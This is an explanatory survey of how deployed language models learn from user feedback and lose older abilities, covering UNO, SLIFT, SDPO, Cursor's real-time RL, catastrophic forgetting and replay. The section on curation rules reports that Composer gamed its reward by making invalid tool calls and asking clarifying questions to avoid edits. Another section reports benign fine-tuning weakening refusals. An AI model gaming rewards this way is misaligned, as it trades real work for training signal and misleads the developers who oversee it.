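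Another problem is that GRPO compares several attempts at the same question, whereas a user normally asks once and gets one answer. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, found that RL from one attempt per task can leave better approaches untried. Their method saves a snapshot of the task, makes more attempts from it in isolation, and has the model score these itself, using the user's verdict on the real attempt as a reference point. The model's scores contain errors, so the method helps only if the extra attempts improve training more than those errors harm it. In experiments with two small models, it improved performance on both deployed and unseen tasks and preserved general abilities. The method suits tasks that a computer can replay, such as editing a file. If the user approves the real attempt by mistake, the model would judge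 every further attempt against that mistaken verdict.

### UNO: turning complaints into rules

Many conversations leave no record of their outcome, so developers still have to learn from what users write. Three methods from 2026 extract more from a user's reply than whether the model's response was good or bad. All three use the model being trained to interpret the replies, without help from a stronger model.

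UNO, from Wang and colleagues, turns complaints into rules. If a customer writes that an answer about delivery was too long and left out the price, the model might extract the rules "keep it short" and "state the price". It then rewrites the answer to follow them, and the original and rewritten answers form a preference pair. UNO discards conversations that yield no rules, groups the rest by how similar their requests and rules are, and handles each group separately.

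1. The model guesses, from the request alone, what rules a user might want. UNO scores the distance between the guessed and actual rules from 0 to 1.
2. If the average distance is no more than 0.45, UNO trains a LoRA adapter to prefer the rewritten answers.
3. A judge compares the adapter's answers with the original model's on conversations kept out of training. UNO keeps the adapter only if it wins more than 53% of the time.
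4. If the distance is too large or the adapter fails, UNO trains a critic adapter to predict the user's complaint. The original model writes a draft, gets the predicted complaint and revises the draft.

A new request goes to the adapter for the nearest group, or to the unmodified model if no group is close. Wang and colleagues treat surprising feedback cautiously because it may be either valuable knowledge the model lacks or an error, and the model can't distinguish the two. They call this the Signal-or-Noise Dilemma. The true mattress policy would be as surprising to the shop's assistant as a false one.

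Wang and colleagues tested UNO mainly on MemoryBench, where a language model simulates the user. UNO had the highest score on all four groups of tasks with both Qwen3-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Simpler training on UNO's own preference pairs often made the models worse. On tasks with long inputs and short answers, Phi-4 scored 46.5 before training, 52.6 with UNO, 39.0 after supervised fine-tuning, and 32.6 after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better answer in each pair. With a second batch of logs, UNO improved further on most tasks.

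The check after training mattered more than the filter before it. Measuring the distance between rules saved computing time, but the judge could reject failed adapters without this measurement. When the researchers skipped the check and kept the last version of each adapter, Qwen3-8B scored 69.2 on short requests with long answers, about five points below the untrained model. However, the judge was the original model, and its instructions made the user's rules the primary standard for a good answer. If a customer's complaint is mistaken, this check will favor an adapter that has learned the mistake.

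Wang and colleagues do not report a separate test of older abilities. UNO does not change the original weights and uses the unmodified model for unfamiliar requests, which should limit forgetting, but an adapter could still do worse on some requests in its own group. The extra drafting and revising also makes answers take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average.

### Selective self-learning: deciding how widely a lesson applies

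The method in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, called SLIFT, tries to stop a model from learning to assume a tiny flat whenever someone asks for a sofa. It splits a reply into separate points and puts each in one of three classes:

- Fix: something every valid answer to the original request needed, such as a correction of a wrong fact.
- Spec: a compatible preference that a valid answer could have left out, such as the size of the flat.
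- Null: anything that gives no reliable direction for improvement, such as a new request or simple thanks.

SLIFT then trains two LoRA adapters. The "Generalist" learns only from Fix points. For each position in the logged answer, let G be its output probabilities, H the original model's probabilities when it can see the Fix points, and B the original model's probabilities without them. The loss averages

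KL(G‖H) + 0.5 · KL(G‖B)

over the answer. The first term moves the Generalist toward what the original model would have said with the correction in view, and the second holds it close to its old behavior. The other adapter, the "Specialist", learns from Spec points. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change for the Generalist to make.

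The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 15,000 exchanges from WildFB, the dataset that Peng and colleagues built from WildChat. Of the points in users' replies, 19% were labeled Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. A separate model agreed with 83% to 85% of the labels in each class. If the labels are roughly right, about four fifths of the points didn't justify changing the model's default behavior.

The table gives results on three benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, AlpacaEval 2.0 compares its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The last column shows how often a reward model rated the new answer above the one in the log.

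| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Pro | Preferred to logged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on rewritten answers | 81.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 76.9 |
| DPO | 82.0 | 43.8 | 61.9 | 77.1 |
| Self-distillation from whole replies | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 | 75.7 |
| SLIFT | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 | 78.8 |

SLIFT was the only method that didn't lower every score, and it left MMLU-Pro almost unchanged. Ministral3-14B showed the same pattern. Much of the benefit came from training examples that taught the Specialist when to leave an answer alone. Without them, Qwen3-8B fell to 72.2 on IFEval and 59.5 on MMLU-Pro, well below the untrained model.

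The study also gives a reason to discount results from simulated users, including much of the evidence for UNO. A judge model found that 97.0% of simulated users' first replies in MemoryBench were relevant, explained what was wrong and suggested a specific change, compared with 50.4% of real users' first replies in WildFB. Wang and colleagues note that human annotators couldn't tell MemoryBench's logs from real ones, but evidently a conversation can look real and still be unusually easy to learn from. In a two-round test on MemoryBench, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average from 49.2 to 53.1 in the first round and 54.9 in the second.

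### Self-distillation: learning from hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses the whole reply, without splitting it into points or rules. Its method is self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which trains the model toward what it would have said if it had already seen the user's reply. Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's answer and o the user's next message. For each token yᵢ, SDPO compares the probability the model gave it originally with the probability it gives when o appears in the prompt as a hint:

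Aᵢ = log [p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

If a user's complaint lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, A is about −1.1, and training makes that token less likely. If the user's reply raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.95, A is about 0.05. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model says yes but adds an explanation, and the user objects. Given the objection, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages those words in particular. When the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, A is close to zero, so some filtering is automatic.

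The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 conversations (about 50,000 exchanges) from WildFeedback. WildFeedback is a selection of roughly 3% of WildChat, weighted toward conversations with complaints, corrections or requests for revision. They also trained on the same number of conversations chosen at random.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Math and coding | MMLU-Pro |
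|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, SDPO on selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, SDPO on random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, none | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, SDPO on selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning on logged answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |

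The last row shows how much a model can degrade when it is trained to imitate a log. Older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the answers in this log, and users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Training on the same log with SDPO avoided nearly all of that damage, though the smaller model still got slightly worse at math and coding, as did the larger one when trained on random conversations.

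Qwen3-8B showed no change on three further tests of knowledge and common sense. In another experiment, the model learned three of a simulated user's preferences, such as avoiding emojis, one after another over 1,500 exchanges, and it kept the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. These preferences were compatible and concerned only style, so the result is weak evidence that a model would keep its ability to do arithmetic.

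The SLIFT researchers reran SDPO and every score fell, which contradicts these results. They used a different selection of conversations and trained a LoRA adapter, and either difference could have affected the result. They were also testing a competitor to their own method. Until someone reconciles the two studies, a developer can't assume that self-distillation is safe on a new log.

The three methods would probably treat the mattress conversation differently. "Great, thanks" gives UNO no rule and SLIFT no Fix or Spec point, so neither would reinforce or correct the wrong answer. SDPO might reinforce it a little, because a model shown the customer's pleased reply may give the same answer a higher probability. The paper's theory supports this. Under idealized assumptions about users and the model, the log-ratio for a whole answer equals, on average, the user's hidden reward minus a normalizing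 term, so training favours whatever pleases the user. The researchers also warn that SDPO can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

### How Cursor retrains Composer

Cursor applies this kind of learning to a commercial product, in a process it calls real-time RL. Daily Dose of Data Science dates Cursor's account of it to March 2026. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer. Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards, calculates an update to all the model's weights, and tests the new version for significant regressions. If the results are good, it releases that version and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours, so the data are fully or almost fully on-policy. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of data to make progress.

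Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before responding | −10.3% |

These are a company's results for its own product, and Jackson and colleagues don't give starting rates, margins of error or the length of the test. The first two measures also closely resemble the rewards used in training. The results suggest that the loop improved what it was meant to improve for real users, which benchmarks with simulated users can't show. The results don't show whether the surviving edits were correct.

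Cursor's tests before release include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the tasks have a median of 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. The requests are also shorter and vaguer, like those of real programmers. CursorBench is therefore a good check on coding, but it doesn't test other abilities, and Cursor gives no long-run measure of forgetting. A coding company may not mind if its model gets worse at French, but a company that wants a general assistant would have to measure such losses separately.

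### How a model exploits curation rules

Composer learned to make invalid tool calls because Cursor's data cleaning discarded them. Cursor doesn't publish its reward values, but suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. A genuine attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average on a task where Composer succeeds 20% of the time, and 0.6 on a task where it succeeds 80% of the time. An invalid call produces no training example, which has the same effect as a reward of 0. That is better than −0.6 but worse than 0.6, so training encourages invalid calls only on the hard tasks.

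The clarifying questions arose in a similar way, because part of the reward depended on edits and a question involved none. Tab's designers had deliberately made silence the better choice when a suggestion was unlikely to be accepted, but nobody had intended Composer to use questions to avoid editing. Some questions are useful, but Jackson and colleagues explain that a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited. They noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring.

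A filtering rule is therefore part of the reward, even when its author thinks of it as cleaning. This also applies to supervised fine-tuning. If a model trains on its own accepted answers, those answers become more likely and the rejected ones have no direct effect, which is the same update as in RL with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The model can't change which examples reach the filter while the log is fixed, but once it writes the next log, it can get more examples accepted by producing whatever passes the filter, whether or not the answers are better.

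The same filtering rule can push a model in opposite directions under different kinds of training. Suppose the shop discards every conversation that the assistant hands over to an employee, because it's unclear who solved the problem. If the shop fine-tunes the assistant on accepted conversations, discarded ones count as 0 and accepted ones as 1, so the assistant hands over fewer conversations, even when it needs help. If the shop uses RL with a penalty for failure, a 0 is better than a likely penalty, so the assistant hands over more of the difficult questions. Before adding a filter, a developer should work out how the model could change its behavior to avoid the filter or benefit from it.

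The *Composer 2 Technical Report* discusses another filter of this kind, in which some developers exclude outputs that exceed the maximum length from training because an unfinished attempt may not deserve a penalty. Studies of the practice disagree, but Du and colleagues, whom the report cites, found that it made outputs grow too quickly, possibly because overlong attempts were not penalised. Cursor saw no benefit in small trials and kept such outputs in training. Its engineers also had to add rewards to discourage model habits they hadn't foreseen, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments.

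Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when a model serves real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will object. They see each attempt to exploit the reward as, in effect, a bug report. The argument is persuasive for failures that users can see or that change a number the company monitors, such as the edit rate, which fell. The mattress answer satisfies customers and leaves a normal-looking log, so the shop would learn of the problem only through returns.

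## Why training on new data erodes older abilities

Even if the furniture shop fixes its labeling problem and trains its assistant only on correct answers, the assistant can get worse at arithmetic or French. Training on answers about mattresses changes weights that these abilities also use. The damage from one training step depends on the step's size and direction, and on how sensitive the old abilities are to changes in that direction.

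### How one training step changes the old loss

Let L_old be the model's loss on older material, such as arithmetic, and L_new its loss on the shop's conversations. Their gradients are g_old and g_new, so one step on the new data at learning rate η changes the weights by −η g_new. If the step is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the effect on the old loss:

change in L_old ≈ −η g_old·g_new + ½η² g_newᵀ H_old g_new

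If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the dot product g_old·g_new in the first term is positive, and a step that helps with mattresses also helps with arithmetic. If the gradients are at right angles, the first term is zero. If they point in opposing directions, the step raises the old loss.

The second term uses the Hessian H_old, a table of the old loss's second derivatives, to measure how that loss curves along the step. The weights can move a long way in a flat direction without doing harm, but even a short move in a sharply curved direction is harmful. This term matters most when the model has learned the old material well. The old loss is then at a minimum, so g_old is zero, the first term vanishes, and every direction is flat or uphill. A small step on new data therefore can't improve the old ability and will probably damage it.

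*RL's Razor* (2025) measured something close to the first term, with pictures of clothing as the old task. At each step, the researchers compared the direction of the update with the direction that raises loss on the old task. The two directions aligned more closely in steps that produced a larger change, measured by KL divergence, in the model's outputs on the new task.

### An example with two weights

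A model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, can show forgetting. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. Both weights start at 1. The old case is x = (1, 1), whose correct answer is 2, and the model gets it exactly right. The new case is x = (1, 0), whose correct answer is 3, but the model predicts 1.

The new gradient is (−2, 0). The old gradient is zero and all four entries of H_old are 1, so by the formula the old loss increases by ½η² × 4 = 2η², or 0.02 with a learning rate of 0.1. Before the second step, the old gradient is (0.2, 0.2) and the new one is (−1.8, 0), so they now conflict. The first term, which reflects this conflict, adds 0.036 to the old loss, and the second adds 0.016. From here on, the conflict between the gradients causes most of the increase in the old loss.

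| | Weights | Prediction for new case (answer 3) | Prediction for old case (answer 2) | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| After one step | (1.2, 1) | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| After two steps | (1.38, 1) | 1.38 | 2.38 | 0.072 |
| End of training | (3, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| A better solution | (3, −1) | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The last row shows that the model had enough capacity for both cases. Training on the new case didn't find that solution because x₂ is zero there, so the gradient never changes w₂. To learn that w₂ should fall to −1, the model needs some information about the old case.

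Suppose the new label was wrong and should have been 1. The model already predicted 1, so the gradient would have been zero with the correct label. The wrong label alone destroyed the old ability and made the new prediction wrong. Removing that example would have prevented both, so a filter for wrong labels can also reduce forgetting.

Some wrong labels should cause more forgetting than others, because training pulls the model only weakly toward a label it already gives a high probability. If the shop's assistant gives the wrong mattress answer 95% of the time, training on that answer pulls with a strength of only 0.05. This further entrenches the error but probably does little damage elsewhere. The model gives a low probability to a mistaken correction, such as an employee's wrong edit of a good answer, so training on it pulls much harder and is more likely to damage other abilities.

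### How much the learning rate matters

Halving the learning rate halves the first term of the formula and quarters the second, but training then usually takes more steps. If two half-size steps take the weights to the same place as one full step, the loss on the old data is the same. Smaller steps help more clearly when part of the movement is random zigzagging between batches of data, because twice as many random steps of half the size cover, on average, half the squared distance.

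The learning rate can greatly affect how much a model forgets. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions and tested it on nine older abilities, including coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the settings with the best chemistry score, which a developer testing only chemistry would choose, gained 36.8 points on chemistry but lost 8.5 on the older abilities. Settings chosen to do well on both gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4.

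The trade-off was worse for questions from the American bar exam. At its best compromise, supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. A form of self-distillation did better, gaining 26.7 and losing 5.4. But when the researchers allowed a loss of no more than two points, the gain fell to 7.3 with supervised fine-tuning and 8.6 with self-distillation. They tried only these two methods, and another might do better, but choosing the learning rate carefully doesn't eliminate forgetting on every task.

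Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that wouldn't require testing old abilities. They tracked the loss on the new task and how far the weights had moved, but neither distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others. This fits the formula, in which moving the weights the same distance can be harmless in one direction and very harmful in another.

### Where forgetting occurs in a language model

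A language model's last layer has a row of weights, called an output embedding, for each token it can produce. The model multiplies its internal summary of the text so far by each row to get a score for each token, then converts the scores to probabilities. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced a large part of forgetting to the rows for tokens that rarely appear in the new data.

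Researchers trained six models on Korean text, each time freezing one group of weights to measure how much this reduced forgetting. In five of the models, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51% without hindering the learning of Korean. Freezing the corresponding weights in the input layer made almost no difference. The sixth model, the smallest, collapsed at its best learning rate but followed the same pattern at a lower one.

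The cause is a combination of how the loss works and how the usual training algorithm, Adam, sets its step sizes. If token t is the correct next token, the gradient for its row is (p_t − 1)h, which raises its score. If it isn't, the gradient is p_t·h, which lowers it. The row for a French word that never occurs in the new data gets only the second kind, so every step lowers its score. Each push is tiny, but Adam rescales it:

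step = η × average gradient / (typical gradient size + ε)

The constant ε is normally 10⁻⁸. A weight with a steady gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ therefore takes 83% of a full step, almost as much as a weight whose gradient is a thousand times larger. If ε is 10⁻⁴, the weight with the smaller gradient takes 0.05% of a full step, while the other still takes 33%.

Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer only. This removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, and the models learned Korean about as well as they did without the change. The benefit varied a lot between repeated runs of the smallest model. The change had to be in place during training. Editing the drifted rows afterwards recovered less than 5% of what the models had forgotten, because other changes had meanwhile compensated for the drift.

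Korean is an extreme case, since it uses many tokens that are rare in English text, and vice versa. With ordinary English instructions as the new data, the same change removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. More of the forgetting occurred in the middle of the network, where the model also stores what it is learning. Freezing the feed-forward blocks there removed 28% to 45% of the forgetting, but also 4% to 15% of the learning.

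The shop's log is probably closer to the English instructions, although a log with no French or code would put the tokens for those at risk. The shop can estimate this risk before training by counting how often each token occurs in its log. For a given model, the new data that lacked the most vocabulary caused the most forgetting, but the count doesn't predict how much a model will forget.

### Whether lost abilities are erased or hidden

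A model that fails a test may have lost the knowledge or may still have it but not use it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed an experiment to distinguish these cases. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The old and new gradients pointed in opposite directions at the start, which makes the first term of the formula harmful.

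To check whether the model had retained the old facts, they trained it briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It could answer the test questions only if it had retained those facts, because the brief training didn't cover them. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they ran this test early in the new training, and to 96% when they ran it at the end. The model had kept almost all the facts but had stopped giving them as answers.

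In some cases, a lost ability returns without any old data. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small model two groups of invented facts, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists. They then trained it on new facts with answers from B's list. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined.

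The researchers argue that every new example at first trains the model to prefer answers from B's list. This shifts the model's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, so B's answers outscore A's, but the differences between the facts survive. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shift becomes counterproductive, and training reverses it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the slow, lasting decline. When the researchers subtracted the shared shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper.

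Palit and colleagues found the same collapse and recovery in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, when they taught it facts about invented people. When they taught it which companies make certain real products, its older knowledge never recovered. Because the kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, the shared shift stayed useful and training did not undo it. But when the researchers removed the largest direction from the update to each table of weights, most of the old facts returned. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

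The shop's conversations also have a lot in common, so its assistant might well behave like the model that learned about products, with old knowledge hidden while training continues. That is a guess based on one small model and one kind of knowledge. It is also unclear how often such a repair would work, given that Han and colleagues recovered so little by editing the output layer after training. Han's group measured loss on whole passages, whereas Palit's group tested recall of single facts and edited other layers.

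Measurements on widely used models also suggest that some of what they seem to forget is hidden rather than lost. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions, question by question, so that gains on some questions couldn't mask losses on others. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with more in questions about culture and general knowledge. Some models specialized for coding would answer a question about a US president and then add code, which made the answer hard to extract. Joshi and colleagues similarly found that most of the loss was in tests that require written answers, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable.

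A customer who writes in French gets a bad answer whether fine-tuning has erased the assistant's French or only hidden it. But the shop can probably restore a hidden ability with a little training, whereas the assistant has to relearn an erased one from data the shop may not have.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

Chat models learn late in training to refuse harmful requests, and further fine-tuning can undo this even when the new data are harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In 84 of these versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

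Most of these versions were trained with LoRA on only 1,600 examples. The effect depended heavily on the type of data. Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. Another general collection weakened them in 18 of the 21, and coding instructions in 15. School math problems weakened refusals in only one model, and medical exam questions in none. For Llama 3.1 8B, compliance rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% after LoRA training on the three instruction collections, and to between 54% and 84% when the researchers trained all the weights.

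*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this loss as catastrophic forgetting. Its researchers found that two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, became easier to misuse after training on school mathematics, film reviews or code. Cao's group asked whether the models had forgotten which requests are harmful. For each original model, they built a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a request is harmful. They then applied the probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

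At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful ones. Just before the answer began, however, the median gap between harmful and harmless requests was 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The models could still distinguish the requests but were less likely to act on the distinction. The result was less clear for requests from other sources, where the versions with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request. A probe can also detect information that the model does not use.

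Refusals can also return quickly. In another experiment by Zheng and colleagues, training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples with instructions to be absolutely obedient reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals then raised the score to about 99%.

This is a problem for automated curation because the examples that weaken refusals can have correct labels. A log of helpful answers to customers resembles Alpaca more than a medical exam, and a filter that removes wrong answers would keep all of it. Chance also affects the outcome. Versions that differed only in the random seed differed in compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so one harmless update is weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

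### Whether larger models forget less

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models forget less. Harmon and colleagues found that they forgot somewhat less. Similarly, in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights kept its ability to translate other languages much better than one with 0.5 billion. But *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports more forgetting in larger models. *CapTrack* (2026), which tested a wide range of abilities, found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting, except that small models did worse on a few abilities, such as citing sources.

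One reason for the disagreement may be that larger models start with more ability to lose. In *RL's Razor*, larger models had better general abilities to begin with, but models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all lost about the same amount of old ability for a given gain in new ability. Another reason is that other factors usually vary along with size, including the length of the original training and the amount of new data. Marek and colleagues found that longer original training can use up a model's spare capacity. In Han and colleagues' study, the 12-billion-weight model forgot little Korean-free text at first, but its forgetting rose by about 70% when the training data grew from 40 to 160 million tokens.

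Most of these models have no more than 32 billion weights, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models. Within that range, using a larger model doesn't reliably protect against forgetting.

### When a model loses the ability to learn

Repeated training can also make a model worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested this with image networks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained the networks on a long series of tasks that each involved telling apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, although the tasks were no harder. Many of the networks' units had become inactive or redundant.

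Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least useful units during training. It scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent steps. A reset unit gets new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so at first it doesn't affect the network's output. The method then waits a while before it can reset that unit again, so that the unit has time to become useful. In one experiment, it replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 steps. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn, and methods that kept the weights small also helped.

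Language models lose plasticity too, but slowly. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* trained models with 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation and periodically tested how efficiently a copy could learn Vietnamese. All of them eventually got worse at it, but doubling a model's size made the decline start about 1.8 times later. Extrapolating from this, the researchers expect the decline to begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with a billion weights and after 9 trillion in one with 7 billion. Three of the smaller models also declined when the languages were mixed together throughout, so plasticity loss doesn't require abrupt changes of task.

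If the shop trains on a million tokens a night, it would need 1.8 million nights to reach the lower figure. But the number of separate rounds may matter more than the number of tokens. At one round every five hours, a model would complete 2,000 rounds in about 14 months. The shop might also start with a small model that has already lost some plasticity during its long original training. Forgetting is the more urgent problem because it can become severe within a few hundred steps.

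Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, is optimistic about both problems. According to the summary of a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast episode, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The two-weight example supports a weaker version of this claim, because a solution that preserved the old ability existed but training didn't find it.

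The published experiments don't show that continual backpropagation would find such solutions. The object-recognition series tested each network only on its current task. In another experiment, the researchers kept training on the old classes to study plasticity separately from forgetting. Resetting the least useful units may spare the ones that old abilities depend on most, but ordinary gradient steps still change those units. In the two-weight example, the new case would still pull w₁ to 3 and give no reason to change w₂.

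## Protecting older abilities during training

The two-weight model lost its old ability because the new example contained no information about the old one. Replay supplies that information by mixing earlier material into the new training data. A developer can also limit the update by training the model only on answers it would currently give, by training a small number of added weights, or by penalizing changes to the weights that old abilities depend on. Each of these methods uses extra computing power, requires stored data, or reduces how much the model learns from the new data.

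### How much to replay

Training with replay takes more computation. If the furniture shop trains on 1,000 new conversations and adds 250 older examples of similar length, it needs about 25% more computation. If it adds 1,000, it needs about twice as much as it would without replay.

Replaying a small share of the old data during training seems to bring much of the benefit of replaying all of it. In *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026), researchers adapted a model that predicts airflow around cars to 31 new cases. Keeping a tenth of the old cases in the training data reduced errors on the old task by 16% to 21%, compared with no replay. Keeping half reduced them by 30% to 35%, and keeping all of them by 36% to 42%. Choosing a varied tenth instead of a random one improved the result by only one or two percentage points.

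Beyond some level, more replay may not help. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes four rounds of further training on a driving model. When original data made up half of the mix, the model's loss on the original task rose by 4.3%, within the researchers' limit of 10%. With shares of 67% and 80%, the loss rose slightly more, by 4.6% and 5.4%, and the driving score was slightly lower. Differences this small could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the extra replay helped.

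A developer can also vary replay during training. *MSSR* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives each stored example an estimated memory strength, which fades over time, and faster if the model's loss on the example is high. It replays the weakest examples more often and gradually lengthens the gaps between replays. After training on three datasets in turn, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.5 on three tests with this method, compared with 52.8 with replay at fixed intervals and 52.1 without replay. The method took about 5% longer than fixed replay and worked best when old examples initially made up 10% to 20% of a batch.

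*Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026), on heart ultrasound images, takes a more direct approach by testing the model on old tasks after every pass through the data and giving replay more weight when its scores on them fall. This responds to measured forgetting, but the developer needs a test for every ability worth protecting.

### When the original data are unavailable

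The shop probably can't replay its assistant's original training data, because most developers of open models don't publish theirs. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, a study of manufacturing, points out that factories often can't store even their own historical data for retraining, because of its volume, governance rules or the limits of their systems.

A language model can generate a substitute for its earlier training data. Marek and colleagues first tried this on a tiny model that learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. With ordinary training, the model lost its earlier abilities each time it learned a new task. When they saved a copy of the model before each new task and used the copy to generate examples of the earlier tasks, the model kept all its abilities.

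They compared two ways of using such text. A developer can train the new model to reproduce it with the ordinary loss, or can use it for a KL penalty. If the old model wrote the text, the two methods push in the same direction on average, because

KL = average of [log p_old(x) − log p_new(x)]

over texts x that the old model generates. The first term doesn't depend on the new weights, and the second is the ordinary loss.

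The KL penalty is less noisy than the ordinary loss, though. Suppose the old model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and the new model still does the same. The penalty is then zero and doesn't change the model. The ordinary loss still pushes the model toward whichever word the old model produced, with a strength of 0.1 if it was "yes" and 0.9 if it was "no". Over many samples these pushes cancel, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, but in a small batch they may not.

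The choice of loss mattered most when the replay text came from a source other than the model itself. Marek and colleagues used about 200,000 examples to teach Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, and they tried two sources of replay. One was text that Llama generated when given only the marker that begins a document, such as the opening of a medical paper, a history of Cinderella and some Python code. The other was training data for a different model, OLMo 3. Both sources almost eliminated forgetting with the KL penalty, but with the ordinary loss, replaying the OLMo data caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without any replay.

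The researchers explain that the ordinary loss trains Llama to write like the OLMo data, which is one more new task. The KL penalty uses the same text only to discourage changes in Llama's predictions. The KL penalty is therefore the better choice when replay data comes from another source, even though it requires running the old model alongside the new one or saving the old model's probabilities.

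### When a model has no room left

Replay can't preserve everything in a model that has no spare capacity. According to research that Marek and colleagues cite, a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so one with 6 million weights can hold at most about 3 megabytes. They fine-tuned two small models on Spanish, with a KL penalty to protect their English. The first, originally trained on 20 tokens per weight, learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The second, originally trained on 17,000 tokens per weight, could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Adjusting the strength of the penalty only changed how much English it lost for a given gain in Spanish.

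Further runs on English and Spanish showed the same limit. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target level of Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach that level within 100 passes through the data. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same starting loss, although replay made more difference than size.

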